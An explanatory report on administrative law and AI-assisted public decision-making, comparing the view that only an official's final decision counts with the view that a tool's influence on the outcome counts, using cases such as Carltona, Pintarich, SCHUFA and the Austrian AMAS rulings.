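# When AI Assistance Counts as Taking Part in a Public Authority's Decision

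## How a regulator reaches a decision and where AI tools enter

A public authority is a body that exercises legal powers over people or firms, such as a regulator, a benefits office or an immigration service. Public authorities have used computers for decades to keep files and calculate payments. Many now also use AI tools to sort applications, choose firms for inspection, summarise evidence and draft rulings, but they usually say that an official still makes every decision. In the United States, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues counted 157 uses of AI across 64 federal agencies in 2020. About two years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted over 1,200, including planned uses, as Karanicolas reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (2024). Whether an official does make every decision matters legally because administrative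 law, the rules on how public authorities use their powers, attaches many duties to decision-making.

### The path of a case

The Lettings Authority, a regulator invented for this example, licenses the agents who let homes to tenants and can fine them or withdraw their licences. It receives 10,000 complaints a year and has enough staff to examine 1,000 of them.

A case starts at intake, when the Authority records a tenant's complaint. The Authority then selects which complaints to examine, because it can examine only one in ten. Real regulators face the same constraint. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles complaints about the misuse of personal data, still records and briefly assesses every complaint. But a new framework gives its case officers more freedom to archive lower-risk ones, as Boguslawski and Figueiredo report in *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based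 triage for data protection complaints* (2026).

If the Authority selects the complaint, an official establishes the facts by asking the agent for the tenancy contract and bank records and hearing both sides. She then assesses the facts against the law, deciding whether the agent kept a deposit that belonged to the tenant and whether that deserves a fine. Assessment often involves discretion, meaning the law leaves the official a choice. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian government agencies, gives two typical signs of discretion: a statute that says the decision-maker "may" do something, and a standard that calls for judgement, such as whether somebody is a "fit and proper person".

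The final decision is the act with legal effect, here the fine or the loss of the licence. The Authority sends it with written reasons that set out what the official found and why that led to this outcome. An agent who disagrees can appeal, usually to a tribunal, which in many systems can reconsider the facts and replace the Authority's decision with its own.

Judicial review is narrower. A court examines whether a public authority acted lawfully, which means that it had the power to act, followed a fair procedure, considered the right things and reasoned sensibly. The court does not ask whether it would have imposed the same fine. If it finds a legal fault, it normally sets the decision aside and leaves the authority to decide again. In the United States, as Karanicolas explains, a court may set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise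 unlawful. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, said at a panel that Government Executive covered in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that, in practice, the court looks for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and the decision. She warned that an agency may struggle to show one if nobody can tell how its tool got from the evidence to the decision.

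Everything before the final decision is preparatory, meaning that it has no legal effect of its own. Examples include an inspector's notes or an internal memo that recommends a fine. Courts will not usually hear a challenge to the memo alone, so the party under investigation has to wait for the fine and then argue that the faulty memo made it invalid. This makes sense because the memo binds nobody and investigations might never finish if every step could go to court. But the arrangement assumes that a final decision eventually comes.

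### Fixed rules, risk scores and language models

Software can issue the final decision itself, which causes little difficulty for a payment that follows a formula in legislation but more when the decision involves discretion. Australia's Administrative Review Council took the view in 2004 that systems that make decisions, rather than help someone make them, generally suit only decisions without discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman adds that the courts have not yet settled whether an official must exercise every discretion in person, and tells agencies to get outside legal advice before they automate a discretion. So for most significant decisions the software helps an official decide, and the disagreement is over how much it may help.

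Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, distinguish five kinds of software that can provide this help. The simplest is a set of fixed rules that people write into code. The next two are trained models, which derive their rules from past records. Experts can read the rules of a "glass-box" model, such as a logistic regression with published weights, but they cannot usefully read those of a "black-box" model and must test its behaviour from outside. The fourth kind is the general-purpose model, chiefly the language model, which an outside firm trains on a vast body of text and a public authority adapts to its own task. The fifth is the agent, which carries out a series of actions on its own and is still rare in government.

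The differences matter when someone asks for reasons. An official can look up which fixed rule a case met. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the explanation reflects what produced the output.

### Which cases officials examine

A screening tool scores, ranks or sorts cases before an official looks at them. It may flag a case as deserving attention, or filter out cases or facts so that the official does not see them.

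The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, or DVSA, approves the garages and testers that carry out the MOT, Britain's compulsory roadworthiness test. It cannot visit every garage often, so it uses a trained model to set the order of its visits. The model measures how far each record in the agency's testing data differs from the records most like it, and the software turns that score into a red, amber or green rating. A red rating means that a garage's figures look unusual, not that the agency has found a breach of the rules. An honest garage with unusual customers could presumably receive one.

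*A closer look at MOT risk rating*, a post on DVSA's Matters of Testing blog, says that the agency does not use the rating to make decisions about a garage's performance, and that staff review the data again before they plan an enforcement check. But *Operator compliance risk score (OCRS)*, a DVSA privacy notice updated in May 2026, says that the agency uses its risk score for vehicle operators "to decide which vehicles to inspect". The two statements are compatible, because choosing whom to inspect is separate from judging what the inspection finds. Much of the dispute is about whether choosing whom to inspect counts as a decision.

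Fixed rules can do the same job. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which includes or excludes records on set conditions and returns a prioritised list of immigration actions for staff to consider. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Software can also select a large share of an authority's cases. A deputy in the French Assemblée nationale cited the national auditors' 2023 finding that data matching produced 44% of the tax authority's audits, but under 14% of the tax and penalties it claimed.

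### Which facts officials see

Transcripts of asylum interviews can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office now gives its asylum officials a language model that condenses a transcript into a short summary. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster per case than a comparison group. Technical specialists had first checked all the summaries and withdrawn 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot was small, and officials logged their own cases.

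The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. Alex Norris, the responsible minister, announced this the next day in a written answer to Parliament, which the website Parallel Parliament published as *Asylum* (2026). He said that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim and pointed to regular quality checks on interviews and decisions. He did not mention any check of each summary before an official reads it, the safeguard that caught the 9%.

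The Home Office says the tool does not and cannot replace any part of the decision. Open Rights Group, in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, objects that the model writes new text and so can leave out facts relevant to the claim. The harm from such an omission depends largely on how officials saved the 23 minutes, which cannot be determined from time logs. If they read the whole transcript, only faster because they already knew its outline, the harm is limited. If some of them read less of it, they may miss facts the summary left out.

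### Which outcome the tool suggests

Nevada's unemployment agency went further. When someone appeals a refusal of benefits, a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Under the new process, a tool run by Google, evidently built on a language model, reviews the hearing record and the relevant law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must sign. The Nevada Independent, in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, reported that the draft takes about five minutes and the human check another 10 to 30. The contract specifies a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers agree with the tool. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents; the agency's director said both faults were fixed.

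The agency's own account is more favorable. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, describes a tool that makes recommendations to referees who keep "complete decision-making authority", and claims that it had already cut turnaround times by up to 75%. But the launch was still some weeks away when the Arab Times published *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026) on 10 March 2026, so the 75% figure is best read as a hope, or at most as a test result.

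An authority can get suggestions of this kind without a purpose-built system. Government Executive reports that in 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, prompted ChatGPT to classify humanities grants, in fewer than 120 characters each, by whether they fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to end.

An official who departs from an AI tool's suggestion overrides it. In principle, overrides keep the decision in human hands, but officials may not make them when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily, as when a referee signs a wrong draft, or to miss what the automation did not point out, as when an asylum official overlooks a fact because the summary left it out.

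### What depends on the answer

Several duties, including disclosure, depend on how one describes the tool's part in a decision. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, under which public bodies publish descriptions of their tools, is aimed mainly at tools with "significant influence on a decision-making process" that affects the public, and at tools that deal with the public directly. Data in government announced in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) that the government had made the standard compulsory. The published records include the garage rating. In Australia, from 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests.

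When a regulator must explain its decision, reasons that cover only the official's thinking are incomplete if the AI tool's summary or score shaped the outcome.

Human review, in which an official examines a case or a tool's output before the final decision, matters most in EU data protection law. That law restricts solely automated decisions, which have legal or similarly significant effects and which an authority makes without meaningful human involvement. Where it allows them, it generally gives people a right to human intervention. Laws such as the EU AI Act impose duties to assess risk, and the Act's strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Since 2019, Canada's federal government has required a risk assessment for automated decision-making, with obligations that increase with the assessed level of risk.

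The dispute over IPIC shows that how an authority describes a tool can affect what it must disclose. A man who requested IPIC's rules under freedom of information law argued that the tool might fall under the data protection provision on automated decisions, which would entitle migrants to learn something about its logic. The Home Office replied that IPIC only recommends which case to take up next and is "not an automated decision-making tool". The ICO accepted that account in its *Decision notice* (2024) and let the ministry withhold the details. Its ruling concerned access to documents and left the data protection question open. In August 2025, the campaign group Privacy International made a data protection complaint about IPIC to the ICO, Computer Weekly reported.

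Suppose the Lettings Authority installs a tool at all three points. It ranks the 10,000 complaints, summarises the 1,000 files that officials open, and proposes a fine or no fine in each. An official signs every decision. Views differ on whether the tool's work amounts to substantive participation, a descriptive phrase with no legal standing that means a contribution so large that nobody could fairly call the decision the official's alone. On one view it does not, because only the official's final act has legal effect and everything before it is preparation. On another, the tool takes part if the outcomes would have been different without it. On a third view, what matters instead is the tool's purpose and what people stand to lose, so software built to help judge asylum claims carries duties whether or not anyone can show that it changed a particular case.

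## The view that only the official's final decision counts

When the Lettings Authority fines an agent, the official's signature changes the agent's legal position. The tools that ranked the complaint and proposed the amount cannot fine anybody. People who think that only the final decision counts start from this fact. A legislature gives a power to a minister, an official or a regulator, who then exercises it. Clerks have always summarised files and advisers have always recommended outcomes, and nobody calls them joint decision-makers. A court can set aside an unjustified fine whatever helped the official to reach it, and if the fine is lawful and well reasoned, the agent has received everything he was legally entitled to. So on this view a tool creates no new duties. The official must decide properly, as she had to before, and the authority must answer for her decision.

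### What an official may leave to others

The leading British case is *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The government requisitioned a factory under wartime regulations that gave the power to the Commissioners of Works. An assistant secretary in the ministry made the decision, and the owners argued that a commissioner had to make it in person. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene said that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). In law, the official's decision was the minister's decision. According to the case digest *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, Lord Greene added that the minister must answer to Parliament for the decision, and also if he gave important work to somebody too junior to do it.

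*Carltona* supports the view because it separates the work of deciding from responsibility for the decision. But Lord Greene was referring to "responsible officials", people with enough experience for the task. His reasoning does not obviously cover a ministry in which no such person considered the case.

A minister's signature does not always make an order valid. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. The legislation allowed such an order where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism, and both sides accepted that the Secretary of State had not considered the case himself. The Supreme Court later held that he had to, so the order was invalid, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention. On Lord Kerr's provisional view, whether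 a minister must decide in person depends on the structure and wording of the legislation and on how serious the consequences are.

American judges examined more closely what the person who signs must do. In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum fees that firms could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. Legislation required a "full hearing" first. The firms alleged that the Secretary had signed without hearing or reading any of the evidence, and knew only what his staff had told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that an order made that way would be void, because "the one who decides must hear". But he allowed an examiner to take the evidence and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, as long as the officer who makes the findings considers and appraises it himself.

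The Secretary's order began by reciting his "careful consideration of the entire record". Hughes refused to treat this as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy the law just by saying he had considered the record. A public authority makes much the same kind of claim when it says an official still makes every decision.

The firms then got their chance to prove the facts. The Secretary had read their briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, but he had only dipped into the thousands of pages of testimony. Staff who had argued the government's side drafted the findings and discussed them with him in private, and he adopted them with a few changes to the rates. The firms first saw the findings when the order arrived. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court called this procedure a "vital defect" and struck the order down because the firms had no opportunity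 to answer the findings. The firms' lawyers conceded that staff could draft an order if the other side could then contest it before someone who weighed the evidence.

The lawyers also argued that subordinates who sift evidence must present both sides of a disputed point and leave the choice to the decision-maker. An asylum applicant could make the same argument about a language model's summary of her interview.

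After a further order, the firms questioned the Secretary in court about how closely he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this questioning should never have taken place. It reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge on how she reached her judgment, and that administrators deserve similar protection. Under the *Morgan* cases, the final-decision view therefore requires the official to really consider the evidence, but a challenger usually may not ask her whether she did.

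### Whether a decision needs somebody to think

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed payment with both men, then typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter and sent it under a Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano did not read it. In the letter the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. This was about A$318,000 less than Pintarich owed. Relying on the letter, he borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter by mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

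In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), both sides accepted that if the letter was a decision to cancel the interest, the office could not decide again. All three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with Pintarich that the natural reading of the letter was that it cancelled the interest. He still lost, by two to one, because Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority therefore held that the office had made no decision about the interest.

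As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, the majority took this test from an earlier judgment by Justice Finn. In that case, an asylum tribunal member had signed and handed in his decision shortly before new submissions arrived. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind, and the only question was whether he could still change it. Justice Kerr, dissenting in *Pintarich*, objected that a description of how people usually decide, written for a different problem, could not settle whether a decision existed. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether outsiders would see the result as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown a decision by saying that it did not match what they had been thinking. He added that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions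 in bulk, and that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static".

The software in *Pintarich* was a letter template, far simpler than a risk score or a language model. The judges' disagreement still matters, because anyone who holds the final-decision view must explain what makes the official's act a decision, and each opinion creates a problem for that view. If the outward act is enough, as Kerr thought, a letter that nobody read can be a decision, and it is hard to see what the official's involvement adds. If the official must think, as the majority held, then how she used the tool is relevant after all, and her signature alone is weak evidence of a decision.

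A defender of the view could reply that a few seconds of thought is still a mental process. Celantano never turned his mind to the interest, whereas an official who looks at a score and agrees with it has reached a conclusion. That is probably right, but it means an official can pass the majority's test with very little consideration. The majority described their test as a general statement that might not fit every issue, and thought it unlikely that letters would often differ from what officials intended. Kerr doubted this, given how much officials and automated systems now depend on each other.

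### The view applied to software

The Federal Court of Canada (2023) applied the final-decision view to software more directly. In March 2022, a visa officer refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to open an elevator installation business in Canada. Haghshenas argued that the refusal was based on AI, namely Chinook, a tool that Canadian officers use to process applications. The court dismissed his case. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. He reasoned that a court decides from the record whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and that any other approach "would elevate process over substance".

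The officer's notes made this easier to accept. They recorded that the business plan forecast first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients, and budgeted for an office but not a warehouse. Specific doubts like these suggest that somebody had read the plan. They are weaker evidence of this when a language model can write equally specific reasons, as the tool that drafts Nevada's appeal rulings is supposed to do.

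*Haghshenas* is also a poor test of how courts would treat a more powerful tool. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making* notes that nobody briefed the judge on how Chinook worked, and that the government did not rebut the applicant's claims about it. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports the immigration department's account that Chinook displays case data more conveniently, uses no AI for decision-making, and neither makes nor recommends decisions. If so, the judge ruled AI irrelevant in a case where it may have done nothing important. A later Chinook case, *Mehrara* (2024), concerned how much applicants may learn about such a tool. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the court's answer as "not much at all", and doubts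 that Chinook is AI.

The department's other software does more. According to a June 2023 government statement to Parliament, published on openparliament.ca, it sorts some visitor applications and can approve an applicant's eligibility. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. Applications that the software does not approve go to an officer, and only an officer can refuse one. This gives applicants some protection against an automated refusal, but some of them have to persuade an officer that they are eligible when the software has approved the eligibility of others. On the reasoning in *Haghshenas*, this difference would not matter as long as the officer's refusal was reasonable.

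For Chief Justice Hughes, whether the Secretary considered the evidence was a matter of substance, while Justice Brown saw the use of a tool as mere process. One reason for the difference is that the American statute required a full hearing. Canadian courts expect only a low level of procedural fairness towards visa applicants because they have no unqualified right to enter Canada. How well the final-decision view protects people therefore depends on how much the law already requires of the official who makes the final decision.

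Italy has written a version of this view into law. Law 132/2025 confines AI in public administration to a supporting role and leaves the person who decides solely responsible for the outcome. But it also requires public bodies to let the people concerned learn how the AI works and to keep its use traceable. The legislature evidently thought disclosure was still necessary when a person makes the decision.

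The Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, described its own practice in similar terms in October 2026. It said it uses AI in case management, but not to make statutory decisions, which are those that legislation empowers it to make. A complainant can learn from this who decides, but not much about what happens to her complaint first, because "case management" could mean anything from filing letters to ranking cases.

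### What a lower threshold would cost

Supporters of this view also argue that counting every contribution to a decision would be impractical, because almost every public decision now passes through software. An official at the Lettings Authority finds a file with a search function, sorts complaints by date in a spreadsheet and runs a spelling checker over her reasons. If any contribution triggered duties, the Authority would have to record, assess and explain all of these. Businesses similarly argued in submissions to an Australian consultation that a low threshold would burden useful tools and ordinary software. Their concern has some basis in Australia, where the new disclosure duty also covers some programs that do not make the decision themselves.

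The burden could fall on the public as well. If the Home Office gave up its interview summaries to avoid extra paperwork, asylum officials would lose whatever time the summaries save, and applicants might wait longer. People would learn very little from a notice attached to every decision, since it would not show whether the official had used a spreadsheet or a tool that recommended refusing them. The final-decision view is also easy to apply, because an authority knows who signed a fine but may not know whether a score influenced that official.

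These are good reasons not to attach duties to every program an official uses, but weaker reasons for counting only the final decision. A threshold could exclude the search function and the spelling checker and still include a tool that proposes a fine. The amount of work also depends on the duty. Publishing one description of a tool takes much less work than explaining its part in each of 1,000 decisions, so an authority could reasonably accept a low threshold for the description and a higher one for the explanations.

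### When the official only signs

The main objection to the view is that a signature can hide a decision already made. Suppose the Authority's tool proposes a fine in each of forty files, and the official, who has to clear them all that day, glances at each proposal and signs. Legally, she has fined the agents, but they could fairly say that the tool made the decisions.

Defenders answer that administrative law already forbids this. The rule against unlawful delegation bars an official from giving her power to someone the legislature has not authorised to use it. The rule against fettering applies when she keeps the power but follows a policy or a tool without considering the case in front of her.

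Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, apply these ideas to automated advice. On fettering, they cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), in which the housing minister had refused a company permission to dig for gravel on good farmland. His policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had closed his mind to the merits and in effect let a colleague decide. An official who fines every agent for whom the tool proposes a fine is in much the same position.

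Delegation fits software less well than fettering does. A program cannot hold a legal power, so the authority can always reply that it never gave the power away. Fettering does not raise this problem because it concerns how the official used her own discretion.

Kazim and Tomlinson identify other grounds. An official who looks only at a score may fail to consider something relevant or to find out enough about the facts, as English law requires. An official who uses a score for a purpose it was not built for may be relying on something irrelevant. An inspector who treated the DVSA's garage rating as proof of bad testing would be an example. Kazim and Tomlinson acknowledge that, when they wrote, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

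If courts applied them reliably, most of the objection would disappear. The agent could have his fine set aside because the official never considered his case, without any special law about AI.

### Why claimants can rarely prove it

A fine can look the same on paper whether the official weighed it for an hour or signed it after a glance. Courts also assume that she did her job. *Haghshenas* records that Canadian judges presume a visa officer reviewed all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise, and that the officer need not mention every document. The person challenging the decision has to show that it was unreasonable.

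Some claims can succeed without any evidence about the tool. If the agent sent the Authority a bank statement showing that he had returned the deposit, and the official's reasons don't address it, Kazim and Tomlinson would expect him to argue simply that the official overlooked something relevant. That argument doesn't depend on whether automation bias was the cause.

The claim is much harder to prove when the reasons are adequate and the complaint is that officials always do what the tool suggests. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a triage system in which every case flagged as high risk ends in an adverse decision. A court would have to decide whether officials had come to depend on the flags, a habit that probably developed gradually and that few would admit to. The best evidence would be data on how often officials depart from the tool's suggestions. The authority would have to collect that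 data in enough detail and publish it, which Kazim and Tomlinson say is "far from a given". Even then, a high rate of agreement would be ambiguous, because officials would also agree with a tool that was usually right.

The older cases give claimants little encouragement about proving how a decision was made. Adams learned only in 2009, after official papers became public under the thirty-year rule, that a government lawyer had doubted in 1974 whether his detention was valid. The livestock firms found out how little of the evidence the Secretary had read because he testified about it, and American courts have discouraged that kind of questioning since 1941. In *Pintarich* the official readily said that he had not read his own letter, but his evidence helped the tax office. An authority can call the official who sent a letter to show that nobody thought about it, but an agent who wants to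 show the same about his fine will usually have only the letter.

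## The view that influence on the outcome counts

An agent who suspects that the official only signed what the tool proposed can rarely prove it, and under the final-decision view he has little else to argue. People who think that influence counts look at the outcome instead. They hold that if officials fine nearly every agent for whom the tool proposes a fine, the tool takes part in the decision no matter who signs it. The agent then does not have to show that any official was careless. The most important legal support for this view comes from a dispute about a bank loan.

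### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. EU judges read this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national legislation authorises it and protects her rights, or if she explicitly consents. She can then normally ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the result. The organisation must also tell her that it makes automated decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

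The word "solely" seems to favour the final-decision view, because one official with the power to say no might be enough to take a case outside Article 22. The case of a woman known in court papers as OQ tested this. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she thought wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the lending decisions. The data protection regulator of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court what Article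 22 meant.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court held that the word was broad enough to include calculating a credit score, because Article 22 covers acts that affect someone in a similarly significant way as well as acts with legal effect. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. For the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is poor. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a bank "draws strongly" on it in this way.

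The Court's crucial step was to treat the score, rather than the bank's refusal, as the decision. If it had treated the refusal as the decision, it would have had to ask whether the bank's staff did anything meaningful before refusing. When the score is the decision, anything the staff do comes afterwards and matters only as evidence of how much the score affected OQ.

The Court rejected the view that scoring is only a preparatory act and that the bank alone decides. On that view, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her one but generally could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court thought this would leave a gap in legal protection and risk letting organisations avoid Article 22. A preparatory step can therefore be a decision under that article if the outcome depends on it enough.

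Under the judgment, SCHUFA may still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German legislation provided such an exception. They seriously doubted that it did, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

### When one authority both scores and decides

The Lettings Authority would score complaints and fine agents itself. The Court's answer concerned a credit agency that passes its score to somebody else, and its argument about a gap in protection relied on there being three parties. A public authority could therefore argue that the judgment does not apply to it. The authority runs the tool, can find out how it works and answers in court for the fine.

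This argument is weaker than it looks, because an authority that knows how its tool works does not have to tell anyone. If an official's signature takes the fine outside Article 22, the agent also loses his clearest right to information about the tool's logic. The Home Office reasoned similarly when it refused to release the rules of its immigration tool, IPIC. The only company able to explain OQ's score had no duty to explain it to her, and a single authority can put someone in the same position. The Court also reasoned that a score that significantly affects people would otherwise escape the safeguards that Article 22 requires, and this reason applies however many parties are involved.

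A court in Austria soon had to apply the judgment to a public authority of this kind. In 2016 the Arbeitsmarktservice, the public employment service, began to develop a statistical model called AMAS, which estimated how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The model used age group, sex, nationality group, education, health limitations, caring duties, occupation, work history, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered with the service. It did not use motivation, addiction, debt or housing. The service used the estimate to put each jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low prospects, and advisers were to treat the result as the starting point for a conversation about what support to offer. The service planned to make the system compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021.

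In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from that date unless the service could find a proper legal basis for it. The authority conceded that internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but objected that nobody could hold the service to those guidelines and that some advisers might rely on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It pointed to the guidelines, the advisers' training, and their duty to discuss the score with the jobseeker and record any disagreement. The court took a very pure form of the final-decision view. It thought that whether advisers would routinely adopt the score was a matter of how the service supervised its staff and had no bearing on whether the system was lawful.

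In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, waited for the SCHUFA judgment and overturned the lower court two weeks later. It held that AMAS did not fall outside Article 22 just because advisers made the final decision, since the lender in SCHUFA had made the final decision too. A separation between the score and the decision that might be purely formal made no difference. The court accepted that training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive for the group in which a jobseeker was placed.

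The service both produced the score and employed the advisers, and the court did not treat this as a reason to distinguish SCHUFA. The ruling is therefore good authority for applying the influence view to a public authority that both produces a score and makes the decision. However, it is only a national ruling, and the court did not hold that AMAS was an automated decision. It sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings on what else advisers would consider, how much weight they would give those other factors, and how the service meant them to use the score.

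The court accepted that the service could lawfully process the data to estimate people's prospects. But it found nothing in the employment service legislation that would authorise an automated decision under Article 22, and it left open whether another legal basis existed. If the findings showed that the score was decisive, the system would be unlawful without such a basis.

### What one person has to show

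Later rulings have made the test harder for individuals to use. In April 2021 a man asked a credit agency what it knew about him. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019. Such companies check scores before letting customers pay by instalments or on account, and their systems may refuse automatically if the score is poor. The Federal Administrative Court held that the man was entitled to an explanation, because the score was a decisive factor in how companies dealt with their customers. On appeal, the agency asked whether it was enough that it might have contributed to some automated decision about him at some point.

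In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) sided with the agency. It held that a court must identify a concrete decision about the man that the score decisively influenced, and that neither the possibility of such a decision nor the general importance of scores in the trade is enough.

He may want the explanation to find out whether the score harmed him, but he can have it only once a court has established that it did. Formally, the court faulted the lower court's judges for failing to make findings, not him for failing to prove something. But somebody has to supply the facts, and the mail-order company is most likely to have them. An agent fined by the Lettings Authority is better off in one respect, because he can easily point to a concrete decision. He would still need evidence of how heavily the official relied on the tool, and that evidence is in the Authority's files.

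Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty. The Austrian data protection authority opened the AMAS inquiry on its own initiative and examined the system as a whole. The GDPR also requires organisations to show that they follow its principles, which gives a regulator good grounds to demand figures on how often officials override a tool. It is less clear whether this duty requires a public authority to prove that a score was not decisive.

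In November 2025 the European Commission proposed redrafting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to the amendment, and the Austrian judges were still applying the existing text in June 2026. Lenders would probably gain more from the amendment than public authorities, which rarely decide cases under a contract. The amendment would keep the word "solely" and would not settle how much influence makes a score a decision.

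### Australia's disclosure test

Australia's Parliament set a lower threshold with a lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and most businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million must describe certain computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty covers programs that use someone's personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests, for better or worse.

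According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the memorandum that accompanied the bill defines a program as "substantially" related to a decision if it is a key factor in facilitating the human's decision-making, and "directly" related if what it does has a direct connection with making the decision. Typing reasons in a word processor or adding up figures in a spreadsheet does not trigger the duty, but producing a score or ranking of a person in a spreadsheet may, depending on how officials use the result.

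The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published guidance on 30 September 2026, announced in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it indicates how the OAIC will enforce the duty. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) reports that the guidance adopts the "key factor" and "direct connection" tests. The guidance also makes clear that an organisation may remain responsible for a program it bought from somebody else.

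The OAIC goes further on AI. According to the law firm Carroll & O'Dea, in *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026), the OAIC considers that the duty will usually apply when an organisation relies on machine learning or generative AI for a significant decision, unless people extensively oversee and control what the software produces. An authority that uses a language model to summarise files or draft rulings should therefore assume that it must disclose this, unless it has evidence of such oversight. The Austrian court in 2026 in effect assumed the opposite, that a score was not decisive until somebody established that it was.

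Some of the OAIC's examples are borderline. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* quotes one in which an Excel formula scores and triages people who call a domestic violence service. The formula is not AI and does not refuse anyone, but it can still be a key factor in what happens to a caller. In another, which Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) explains, an employer has "arranged for" a program merely by permitting staff to use an AI chat tool to draft performance assessments that determine promotions. A public authority could presumably not avoid the duty by arguing that its officials chose the chatbot themselves. The OAIC also considers who is affected, so a decision with a trivial effect on most people may have a significant effect on a child or a person with a disability.

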